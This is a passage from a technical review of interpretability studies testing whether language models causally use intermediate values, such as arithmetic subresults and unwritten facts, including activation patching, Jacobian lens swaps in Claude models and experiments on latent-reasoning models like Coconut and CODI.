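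A value may be much fainter in a language model than in the small networks. In the small networks, s accounts for 32–47% of the variation in the activation that isn't explained by copies of the inputs and the answer. That share is about 1% for a sum in Ouro-1.4B, and whether the model uses that sum is still undecided. Shalev Merin therefore added noise to the activations used to find the directions, without changing the networks. With s's share reduced to 0.5%, a simpler form of the swap, which uses plain class means and doesn't project out copies, still detected the use of s in all five networks. The jointly fitted form found at most one direction at that share and had no effect.

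Projecting out copies made the simpler form less sensitive when it removed most of s's directions:

| Share of s's directions left after the projection | Detected at full signal | Detected at a share of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 55–67% (copies of z projected out) | 5 of 5 networks | 5 of 5 networks |
| 26–44% (copies of x and z projected out) | 3 of 5 networks | 0 of 5 networks |

In one network, the test with the stricter projection gave the verdict "unused", although a swap without that projection changed the answer in 97% of pairs. So the projection that prevents false successes can also make the test miss a value that the network uses. The added noise affected only the search for directions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the swap would work if the network itself encoded s faintly.

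### A country that is readable and unused

To study a value that a full-size language model uses but never writes, Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B to name the capital of a city's country after three worked examples. For Lyon, the model has to get from the city to France and from France to Paris, but it writes only "Paris".

The test used 1,038 cities in 25 countries for which the model got both the country and the capital right. Averaging the activations for each country gave 24 directions. Because a city's name can hint at its country (a readout from the name's tokens alone is right 38% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing), Shalev Merin projected out the directions of the name as well. This left 99% of the country's directions. The swaps took place after layers 8, 12 and 16, at one of two tokens:

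| What Shalev Merin replaced | Answer becomes the other capital: city's last token | Answer becomes the other capital: prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 85% | 0% |
| The country's directions, with the name projected out | 79% | 0% |
| The name's directions | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

At the city's token, the country's directions account for almost the whole effect, and they are not specific to city names. When the donor prompt was about a person born in another country, swapping the country's directions still changed the answer to that country's capital in 52% of pairs, compared with 76% when the person's whole state was swapped.

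At the prompt's last token, a simple readout that picks the country with the nearest average activation was right 3% of the time before the first layer, 81% after layer 8 and 92–100% from layer 12 on. Yet in the patching sweep, the answer hardly depended on this token until the capital arrived there, between layers 20 and 24. By then the answer no longer depended on the city's token, although the country was still readable at that token 94–96% of the time. So the model seems to retrieve the capital using the country at the city's token, without using the country at the last token.

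This control is easy for two reasons. The country's signal is strong, and almost none of it overlaps with the name. Also, where the country is unused, nothing else in the state affects the answer either, so the swap could only have gone wrong there by activating a dormant route. A harder control would use a place where swapping the whole state changes the answer but swapping only the readable value does not.

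### An arithmetic network that doesn't pass on its intermediate values

The clearest arithmetic example comes from Darade and Thorat, who trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Each prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are 16¹ = 16, then 255 / 16 = 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder of 15 after division by 16 is 15.

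Three ten-layer networks, trained with different random starting weights, got 99.83% of problems right on average. The test used 100 values of N and 5 bases in combinations that the networks had not seen, so they could not have memorised the answers.

Probes suggested that the networks follow the formula. At the token for D, which can receive information from N and B because it comes after them, a linear probe decoded B^D with an R² (the share of variation the probe explains) of 1.00. For N / B^D and its rounded value, R² was 0.96. Probes decoded the answer best late in the network, at the positions that produce the output, with an R² of 0.94.

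A linear regression on the numbers N, B and D themselves reached only 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the two quotients and 0.33 for the answer. The probes' success was therefore not just a matter of adding up the inputs. (A baseline with a separate code for each possible value of N, B and D would have been stricter.)

Darade and Thorat then stopped the output positions from reading D's token at chosen layers, leaving all other connections in place. They number the ten layers from 0 to 9.

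| Layers at which the output positions can't read D's token | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% |
| 0–9 | 32.1% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 1–9 | 35.1% |

Most of what the output positions need from D's token reaches them through layer 1, which reads the token's activation after layer 0. The quotients are most readable after layer 2, and of the layers that could read that version, only layer 3 matters noticeably. But this doesn't settle the question, because probes can already read B^D perfectly and the quotients fairly well after layer 0.

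In the decisive experiment, Darade and Thorat changed what the output positions read from D's token without changing the token's own activation. Attention reads a token through two vectors computed from its activation: a key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a value, which carries the information passed on. At every layer, they replaced these keys and values, for the output positions only, with those of D's token in a donor problem. Each donor problem differed from the base problem in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer.

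| Donor differs in | Base answer | Donor answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

In the base problem N = 255, B = 16, D = 1, the output positions receive the digit position from D's token. With a donor that asks for D = 2, the networks' answer changes from 15 to 0, the donor's answer. The token doesn't pass on the quotient. If it did, a donor with N = 100 would give the output positions 100 / 16 = 6.25 instead of 15.94, and the answer would change to 6, but the networks still answered 15. The token doesn't pass on B^D either, since that would change with B.

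The donors with a different D are also a positive control. With them, the same patch on the same connection changes nearly every answer, so a weak test does not explain the two zeros. Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 68% of the time, which shows that no single layer accounts for the whole effect.

The researchers also searched separately for connections that the networks did not need. With about 28% of the token-to-token connections left, the networks still answered 93.4% of problems correctly. Among these remaining connections, N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes, and the search found no stable connection that combined all three before that point.

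Darade and Thorat claim only that the values at D's token have no effect through the output positions' reading of that token. They did not work out what happens at the output positions, where the networks could still compute B^D and the quotient from the three inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks solve the task without these values. It also covers only small networks trained on a single task, though a five-layer version gave the same pattern. A language model that has learned arithmetic among many other things may work differently.

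Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap in two-layer networks that predict the closing brackets in strings such as ([{}]). Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions for depth had little effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by 1.4.

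It is less clear here that the values are unused. Further experiments by Sharma and colleagues showed that the directions for depth and distance help determine where attention goes. The networks can work without those directions when researchers remove them, but may still use them in normal runs. Darade and Thorat's patches avoid this problem because they replace a value with a different one instead of removing it.

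### Why networks hold values they don't use

Some values are readable before a network has learned anything. Darade and Thorat also probed their networks before training, when the weights were random. At D's token, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's score for the quotients and a perfect score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an even smaller difference in a network that generates molecules. Probes for a molecule's drug-likeness scored 0.586 after training and 0.581 before, although only the trained network could generate useful molecules.

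This is possible because each layer computes many nonlinear mixtures of its inputs, and a probe can combine them. If three neurons output (a + b)², a² and b², a probe with the weights ½, −½ and −½ would read the product ab, although no neuron computes it. A layer with random weights contains enough different mixtures for a probe to approximate many functions this way, even without these exact neurons.

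Training can also produce unused values as a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so if training shapes an MLP to combine N, B and D at the output positions, that MLP also acts on D's token, which has access to the same three numbers. Darade and Thorat suggest this may be why the quotients are readable at D's token, but they did not test it.

Other values are left over from a calculation that happens elsewhere or has already finished. In Shalev Merin's small networks, s spreads from the semicolon to the filler tokens, where the network doesn't use it. In the question about capitals, the country can still be decoded at the city's token after the model has finished using it. Training rewards only correct predictions, so it does little to remove information that doesn't harm them.

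### Does information become readable before it becomes causal?

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether readable information gains influence during training. The study used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks were contrasts between possible answers, with complications such as distracting cues or a learned preference for the wrong answer. None involved arithmetic.

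For each combination of model and training step, Xun trained a probe for the relevant variable, pushed the activation one unit along the probe's direction, and measured how much this changed the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong answer's logit. Xun compared the effect with that of equally long pushes in random directions. From step 1,000 on, the probes were nearly perfect, scoring at least 0.990, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing in random ones.

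Xun concludes that representations "become readable before they become causal". There is good evidence that they become readable, but they hardly ever became causal. Four of the five exceptions came in the first 2,000 steps and moved the answer in the wrong direction. The only helpful effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. It was 2.49 standard deviations above the average random push, and with 48 independent comparisons, at least one effect that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Xun reports it as an isolated result and draws no conclusion about timing from it.

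Xun also reports that readability came first in all 11 cases of one developmental pattern. But the paper defines that pattern by its milestones occurring in the expected order, so the count adds little evidence. A smaller study of two OLMo-2 models found weaker effects in the same direction, which count as weak support under Xun's own rules.

The failed pushes are also hard to interpret because the best direction for reading a variable may not be the one along which the model stores it, and each push changed only one place. Xun gives no result for a whole-state patch there, which would have shown whether the answer depended on that activation at all. The largest average effect in the study was 0.016 logits, which would not have stood out in the two largest models, where a random push typically had an effect of about 0.03.

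The push also changed greatly in size relative to the model's activations. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of one unit was about 26 times the typical component at the first step tested and less than half of it at the last. Xun tried other strengths and found no effect in the 43 cases, which makes it less likely that the push was just too weak. This doesn't rule out that the push was in the wrong direction or applied in the wrong place, or that the model held other copies of the value.

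Xun describes the experiment as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. The results support a negative answer for these tasks, but they don't show that the models make no use of the information, or that they begin to use it later.

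## Ordinary models in which changing the value changes the answer

In some full-size language models, changing an intermediate value does produce the predicted answer, although Xun's pushes rarely moved an answer the right way. Most of the evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They studied the company's Claude models, including Opus 4.5.

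### The Jacobian lens

The lens vectors introduced earlier, one for each token in the vocabulary, come from a Jacobian. This is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives the change in one output number when one input number rises slightly. Here the input is the activation at token t after layer ℓ, and the output is the last layer's state at the same token or a later one, t′. The lens averages these tables over ordinary texts:

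J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t

The slopes from a single text partly reflect how the model uses the activation in that particular text. Averaging across texts keeps the effects that many of them share.

To read an activation **h**, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as if it were a final state:

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ **h**)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and W_U contains the output weights. The result is a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the readout lists the tokens with the highest scores.

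An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the output weights directly, which works reasonably well only in the later layers. Another, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate values. On a set of order-of-operations problems, the Jacobian lens recovered intermediate values substantially better than either.

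For sums, the lens is also less likely than probes and class means to pick up copies of the inputs, because its vector for "21" comes from ordinary text.

### 21, 42 and 49 in turn

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and read the activations at the last token. They number layers by depth from 0 to 100 and report 25 of them. None of the three values (21, 42 and 49) appears in the first third of the network. All three then rise in the ranking together until around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. 42 reaches first place about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the final layers. The reported layers are about four apart, so the order is clearer than the exact depths.

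To test for use, the researchers changed each value in a way that doesn't involve the lens:

1. Average the activations from many problems in which the first intermediate value is some number v, such as 30.
2. Subtract the average from problems in which it is 21.
3. Add the difference to the activation at a single layer while the model works on the original problem.
4. Compare the logit of the answer that v implies with the logit of 49.

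They repeated this for several values of v and at different layers, and did the same for the 42 and the 49.

| Value changed | Predicted answer | Where the predicted answer overtakes 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → v | v × 2 + 7 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 → v | v + 7 | Around layer 79 |
| 49 → v | v | The last few layers |

Changing the 21 has no effect before or after its own band of layers. We would expect this if the model forms the 21, uses it to compute the 42, and does not use it again.

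The evidence is strong, but it covers only one problem with several target values, and the paper gives no success rate across problems. The score also compares only two answers, so a third number could still score higher than both.

The averages in steps 1 and 2 come from arithmetic problems, so adding the difference for v = 30 may raise copies of the inputs, 4 and 17, as well as any stored sum. The timing makes it hard to explain the whole result this way. If the model kept the inputs separate and combined everything at the end, changing the 21 should keep working until then, but it stops working earlier, and changing the 42 starts to work. The model could still go straight from copies of 4 and 17 to 42 without forming a 21, and these curves alone don't exclude that.

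### The same number in two places

In a second experiment on the same problem, this time in Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues addressed the copies more directly by swapping lens vectors at every token, throughout the upper half of the network's layers.

| Swap | Predicted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
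| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 → another number | 42 + the new number | The predicted answer gains probability, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 → another number | Depends on the new sum | Essentially no effect |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the paper that a model uses intermediate values in arithmetic. The researchers put in the same number, 63, in both, and the answer depends on which value it replaces. This would not happen if the swap only made the model write 63 or some larger number, or if it acted through copies of the inputs. Replacing 42 with 63 adds 21, and if that 21 went into the brackets, the answer would be (21 + 21) × 2 + 7 = 91 instead of 70.

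The third row suggests that Sonnet merges "× 2" into a single operation, doubling. The word "doubled" appeared in the researchers' analysis of this problem, but the number 2 never appeared by name.

The last row shows why a failed lens swap is weak evidence that a value is unused. The answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 depends on the 4 and the 17, yet swapping their lens vectors had no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the directions the lens can find. Alternatively, the model may have finished adding before the layers where the swap begins.

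The readout is also less exact than the sequence 21, 42, 49 implies. In the Sonnet analysis, the researchers grouped the 21 with close but incorrect values such as 26 and 29, which the lens can detect while a value is still forming.

### Counts and unwritten facts

Another task tests an unwritten number on more than one prompt. The models saw a short passage broken into lines of similar width, and the researchers asked three questions about it. For one passage with lines of about 46 characters, they swapped the lens vector for each number in the forties with the vector for the number twenty higher.

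| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the passage | Breaks the line at about the right width | No change |

In the second task, the count is an intermediate value because it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Across eleven passages, answers to the first two tasks reliably followed the swap, but line breaks did not. The test is coarse, however, because the first answer should have been 66, and both "sixty" and "seventy" start with S.

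When the model only had to continue the passage, almost no number tokens appeared in the readout. The model must still track the width in some form, because it breaks lines correctly. Whether it uses the form that appears as number tokens depends on what it is asked to do.

The largest set of tests uses factual prompts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have 8 legs. When the researchers replaced the intermediate value "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, with a random replacement from the same category, the predicted answer became the top answer in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

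Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent. The two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth if the animal swap worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8". The model therefore seems to use the unwritten fact before it has the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of a readable value's representation affects the answer. For each of 90 prompts, they built a probe direction for the unwritten fact without using the lens. They averaged activations from other prompts that implied the same fact in different words and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all facts. They then split this direction into two parts: the best match they could build from 25 lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder.

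| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer comes out on top |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two facts | 60% |
| The part of the probe built from lens vectors | 61% |
| The remaining part | 28% |
| The remaining part, with the lens part held at its normal value | 6% |

So most of what the probe reads has little direct effect on the answer. Even the 28% comes mainly from later layers that rebuild the new fact along the lens directions.

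In a broader test on ordinary math problems, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Sonnet's accuracy on GSM8K fell substantially more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its steps. They take this to mean that the model doesn't need to hold intermediate results internally when it writes out the steps. That is plausible, though the removal may also have harmed the model's understanding of the problem.

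### Where the swaps fail

In another set of 192 swaps, swapping numbers worked much less often than swapping facts. Each prompt named a country, month, animal or number word and asked for something about it, such as the capital of France. The researchers replaced the named item with another of its kind. At normal strength, 76 swaps gave the predicted answer, and at double strength 101 did. Swapping countries worked in 42 of 48 cases at normal strength, and swapping number words worked in none of 48.

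Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the directions the lens finds, or it may hold those numbers along directions that don't line up with the lens vectors for the corresponding words. Swaps tended to fail when the original item was weakly present in the readout, and number words were the weakest of the four kinds. Both explanations would also fit the failure to change the 4 and the 17.

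In these 48 trials, the prompt contained the number, as it does with 4 and 17, whereas the swaps that worked in arithmetic replaced results the model had calculated. Perhaps models put calculated results into a form that many later operations can use and leave some input numbers in a form specific to the calculation, but one arithmetic problem is far too little evidence to establish this.

### An invited review and a failed replication

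Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who coauthored several of the patching studies described earlier, found the multi-step arithmetic particularly compelling. The values become readable in separate bands of layers, in the order the calculation requires, and the averaged differences identify the same bands without the lens. Nanda notes that the bands may be less distinct than they look, because the researchers plotted only some of the layers.

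Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts. They replicated several of the paper's results, including those on prompts in other languages and on misspelled words, but did not replicate the arithmetic. Nanda thinks experimenter error and the model's weaker abilities are plausible reasons.

Two other points in the review could help explain the failed replication. First, the lens only approximates the directions a model uses. An error in a vector may do little harm when researchers only read activations, but a swap adds the error to the activation along with the new value. Second, a model that splits numbers into digits, as Qwen does, probably still has a single direction for a value like twenty-two, but an ordinary lens has no vector for it. Nanda doesn't connect this second point to the failed replication, and it would not explain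 failures on problems whose intermediate values have one digit.

The two-hop facts gave a mixed result on Qwen. Swapping the unwritten fact had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be close to the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capitals, in which case changing "France" changes the answer without a separate second step. The difference in depth counts against this explanation for Claude. (In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Shalev Merin did find an unwritten country that the model uses, with directions from class means.)

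The failed replication doesn't refute the result in Claude, but it leaves open how many other models work this way. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the swaps on Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, because the company doesn't release their weights.

Better tools for a second attempt now exist. In *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, Blank released lenses for eight open models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters, but no new arithmetic interventions. The release includes a template lens for Qwen 3.6 27B. This method, from the Anthropic paper, covers words and phrases of several tokens. It averages a model's activations at points where a given word is about to come next, then adjusts the average to separate that word from the others. In 112 swaps of unwritten facts, Gurnee and colleagues found that the template lens worked about as well for long words as for short ones, while the ordinary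 lens did much worse on long words. A version with two-digit numbers would remove one obstacle to testing arithmetic in Qwen.

### A difference that Llama fetches from earlier in a sequence

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, tested a different kind of intermediate value in an open model. They gave the model 29 numbers and had it predict the next one. No number occurs twice, but the steps between consecutive numbers repeat. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 in its first half and ends with 444, 450. In the first half, the step +6 was followed by −8, so the number after 450 is 450 − 8 = 442. The −8 appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

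The model isn't reliable at this task. Its average error over 10,000 sequences was 4.27, although a few large misses may account for much of that. If step sizes from 1 to 9 are equally common, always repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5. The patching experiments therefore use 100 sequences that the model got exactly right.

A linear probe at the token "409" could recover the −8 after layer 7, with an R² above 0.8. A probe for the same step at the last number failed, so the information is local to the earlier token. But the step is 409 − 417, so the probe could have computed −8 from copies of the two numbers.

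To test whether the model retrieves the step from there, Chowdhury and colleagues used a base sequence in which every number is 100. They patched one token at a time, replacing its activations at a chosen layer and all deeper ones with those from the real sequence. They also replaced the last token's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens it reads from, because a row of 100s would not lead the model to retrieve a particular step. If the patched token supplies the −8, the answer should be 100 − 8 = 92.

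The probability of the predicted answer rose sharply when the patch was at the token "409" and began at layer 14 or later. The model used information from the earlier token to determine the step, and applied that step to a number that isn't in the real sequence. The patch didn't simply carry over a finished answer, because the real sequence leads to 442.

That something could be copies of 409 and 417 rather than a stored −8, since 100 + 409 − 417 is also 92. The score is also an average rise in probability, so it doesn't show how often the model would have answered 92.

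Because the replaced query had determined where the model looked, the researchers ran a second test in which they left the query alone and exchanged the keys of the tokens "417" and "409" in the real sequence. Queries are matched against keys, so the model should now retrieve the +6 and answer 456. The probability of 456 rose and that of 442 fell, but 442 stayed more likely. The keys therefore affect which step the model retrieves, but they don't determine it alone. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the information each token passes on also indicates which step it follows.

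## Models built to reason without writing

An ordinary model computes each token of a direct answer in a single pass through its layers. Some newer models do extra computation before answering, without writing anything. They seem promising places to look for intermediate values, since the extra computation is meant to replace written steps.

### Two designs

When a model writes out its steps, it turns its last-layer state at each position into a token, and that token is the input at the next position. Latent reasoning models skip the token and pass the vector itself forward:

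input at step t + 1 = g(**h**_t)

Here **h**_t is the last layer's state at step t. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) describe the two best-known examples, Coconut and CODI, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged, while in CODI it is a small trained network. Both models produce a fixed number of these latent vectors, usually six, and then write the answer.

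Both also learn from written solutions. Coconut starts training with the written steps and replaces them one at a time with latent vectors. CODI learns to solve problems both with written steps and with latent vectors, and its training pushes the state just before the answer in latent mode to match the state that follows the written steps.

Looped models add depth instead of token positions. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times on every token before predicting the next one (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 2026). The loops use the same weights, and each one after the first starts from the state the previous loop produced.

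The extra computation helps, but not always in the way its designers hoped. Shalev Merin asked the smaller Ouro-1.4B for direct answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and it got 6.5% right after one loop, 20% after two, 22.5% after three and 23% after four. The second loop added 13.5 of the 16.5 percentage points gained, and it also improves the model's scores on tests that don't involve arithmetic.

The benefit of latent vectors depends on the task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that on logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer without any latent vectors. The vectors helped more with arithmetic. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed them from a GPT-2 version of CODI, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.8% to 25.6%. This drop may exaggerate the vectors' value, because the model had never learned to answer without them.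 A version of CODI built on Llama 3.2 1B, which learned to answer both with and without latent vectors, scored 41.6% with them and 36.7% without.

### Two values in six vectors

The contents of the vectors are clearest in that Llama model. Researchers tested it on three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 others. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. With the logit lens, the researchers could read the 8 at the third latent vector and the 16 at the fifth. The 24 did not appear at any latent vector, because the written solutions in the training data left out the last step.

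To test whether the model used the intermediate values, they replaced one latent vector at a time with an average of vectors from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate values. When the values differed, accuracy fell only for replacements at the third and fifth vectors.

They then set the fifth vector to the average for a chosen value and checked whether the model gave the predicted answer. In the team problem, changing the 16 to 20 should give 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than when they used a random vector instead, even when the averages came from problems with different wording. The latent vectors don't contain the final answer, so the patch can't have just copied it over. As with class means, averaging also removes much, but not all, of the information about individual inputs.

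The rate of predicted answers was still not very high, partly because the model can still read the original question and solve some of it from there. The researchers therefore averaged the question's activations over 50 versions with different numbers, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averaged vectors with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but those with different values did not help.

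So the intermediate values in the latent vectors are enough to solve some problems, but the model normally relies on the question as well.

Decoding alone would have been much weaker evidence. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten most likely tokens at each latent position for a complete correct solution in which each step's inputs appeared before its result, counting numbers from the question as already available. They found one in 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24–36% of those answered incorrectly. The best of five random solutions from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time.

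They also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed accordingly. For a GPT-2 version of Coconut, this test confirmed a full chain of steps in 67% of correct answers under the strictest criterion. The test shows that the decoded values follow from the inputs, but a value that the model computes and never uses would also pass.

Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on Coconut's schedule but replaced the vectors passed forward with learned filler tokens. Intermediate values were readable more often overall at the filler tokens than at CODI's latent vectors. However, removing the filler tokens reduced accuracy on GSM8K by only 5 points, from 26.4% to 21.4%, compared with 16 points for CODI.

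Removing latent vectors can also be a misleading test of whether a model uses them. A variant of Coconut with a partly shuffled training schedule was more accurate without its latent vectors (39.1%) than with them (30.8%), but the vectors still influenced its output. When the researchers ran it on one problem and inserted the states from another at all the latent positions, its output moved strongly toward the other problem's answer.

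The steps don't form a simple chain either. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent vector at a time to zero in several versions of Coconut and CODI. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models, and some steps mattered much more than others. An early step often affected a late one while bypassing the steps in between. We would expect these results if only some vectors hold values the model needs, but zeroing a vector cannot show which value it held.

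### Which part of the memory carries the calculation

Later positions read a latent vector through its attention key and value, which the model keeps in a cache. Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, patched the parts of this cache separately to find out which ones matter. (These attention values are vectors, not numbers in the problem.)

One of their examples starts with 7 red and 8 blue balls. Alice gives away 2 red ones, leaving 5 red balls and 13 in total. If the intermediate value were 11 instead of 5, the answer would be 11 + 8 = 19. The main donor problem has 11 red balls left and the same 8 blue ones, so its answer is also 19. Other donors share only some of these features.

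The table shows how often 19 became the most likely of four or five candidate answers, where random choice would give 20–25%. The model is a GPT-2 version of CODI. The patch replaced the current hidden state and the attention values that the latent steps had stored in the last four of the model's twelve layers. The calculations are examples of each type of donor.

| What the donor shares with the target calculation 11 + 8 = 19 | Example | 19 comes out on top |
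|---|---|---|
| The main donor | 13 − 2 + 8 = 19 | 98.8% |
| Only the final answer | 12 − 3 + 10 = 19 | 40.0% |
| The 11, the 8 and the answer, but with different starting numbers | 15 − 4 + 8 = 19 | 32.5% |
| Only the 11 | 13 − 2 + 5 = 16 | 17.5% |

The high rate in the first row doesn't show that the patch moved the 11, because a patch that moved the finished answer would also give 19. The second row suggests that the patch didn't move the finished answer, since donors that share only the answer usually fail.

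The last row is closest to the usual test of an intermediate value. If the patch carried only the 11, the model would add its own 8 and answer 19, but it did so no more often than chance. However, the patched attention values may also carry the donor's 5, so the model could use the 11 and still not answer 19.

The third row is the most puzzling. Its donor usually fails, even though it has the same intermediate value, number of blue balls and answer as the successful one, so neither a stored 11 nor a stored 19 explains the failure. Ding and colleagues conclude that the cache carries a calculation tied to its context rather than a reusable number.

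They also narrowed down where the model stores this information. Attention values from layers 8 and 9 (counting from 0) were enough to produce the predicted answer in 88.3% of pairs, while those from layers 10 and 11 did so in 2.9%. Keys alone and the current hidden state alone had much weaker effects. Replacing only the last stored position worked 20.3% of the time, but replacing three or more worked at least 98.4%, so the information is spread over several latent steps.

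The original answer depends on the same part of the cache. When the researchers filled it with attention values from a random problem, the model kept its original answer in only 21.1% of cases. Doing the same to the keys, or to the attention values in the first eight layers, never changed the preferred answer.

This differs from the result for the Llama model, where averaged vectors did carry an intermediate value from one problem to another. The difference could come from the model or from the method. Averaging over many problems mostly removes the details of each calculation, whereas a single donor keeps them all. The latent steps clearly affect the answer in both models, but only the Llama result is evidence of a separate intermediate value that the model can reuse.

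It is also unclear how general either result is. Ding and colleagues trained three more CODI models with different random seeds. All three were accurate, but patching the attention values in layers 8 and 9 gave the predicted answer in only 5–14% of pairs. Patching the whole cache worked in about 90%, so the cache held the information, but not in the same place as in the first model.

In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the latent steps hardly mattered. On the two-step arithmetic, patching the latent steps' part of the cache never gave the predicted answer, while patching the question's part always did, even when done before the first latent step. These models may finish the calculation while processing the question, or reuse the question's numbers when they answer. Erasing the question's cache after the latent steps disrupted the answers, so the models still need it then.

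### When steps disappear

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines problems in which every step depends on the one before. Its researchers trained small CODI models, with three layers, on the rule

s₁ = x₁

s_t = (s_{t−1} × x_t + 1) mod 50

For the inputs 4, 17 and 3, the intermediate value is 4 × 17 + 1 = 69, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 50. The answer is 19 × 3 + 1 = 58, which leaves a remainder of 8. Such an intermediate value is much less likely than a sum to be readable from separate copies of the inputs.

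With three inputs, the researchers could read the intermediate value at all six latent steps using the logit lens. They then changed the second input, 17, so that the model got the original problem wrong, and restored the original activations at one place at a time. Restoring the activation after the second layer at the marker just before the latent steps corrected every answer. Restoring activations at the first latent step corrected about 80% of answers, at the second up to about 70%, and at the later steps none.

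So the value stays readable at several positions after the model has stopped using it there. The failed restorations don't fully prove that it goes unused there, because the other positions still held the wrong value and could have overridden the restored one.

The results differed for the third input, the 3. After the researchers changed it, restoring the latent steps never helped, but restoring the position just before the answer, again after the second layer, corrected every answer. The model seems to compute the 19 early and combine it with the 3 only at the end, which the researchers call late fusion. The calculation still uses an intermediate value, but the latent steps do only the first part of it.

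With four inputs, the model forms both intermediate values. With five or more, usually only the last intermediate value is readable, and sometimes the last two. This was still true with 32 inputs, and allowing up to 20 latent steps didn't make the missing values readable.

The model can often skip steps and still answer correctly because of how remainders work. After multiplication by 10, for example, the only possible remainders after division by 50 are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so most of the information about earlier steps is lost. In general, multiplying by x merges each group of gcd(x, m) possible remainders into one, where gcd is the greatest common divisor and m is the divisor. For m = 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers merge remainders. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs.

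If m is prime, no multiplier from 1 to m − 1 merges any values, so every input matters. CODI got 8–9% of problems right for m = 41, 43 and 47, compared with 44% for m = 50 and 91% for m = 48. With m = 41, the last intermediate value was also no longer readable. Some numbers that aren't prime were also difficult, such as 46 (17%) and 49 (20%). This fits the explanation, since most multipliers merge no values when m is 49, and nearly all multipliers merge either no values or only pairs when m is 46.

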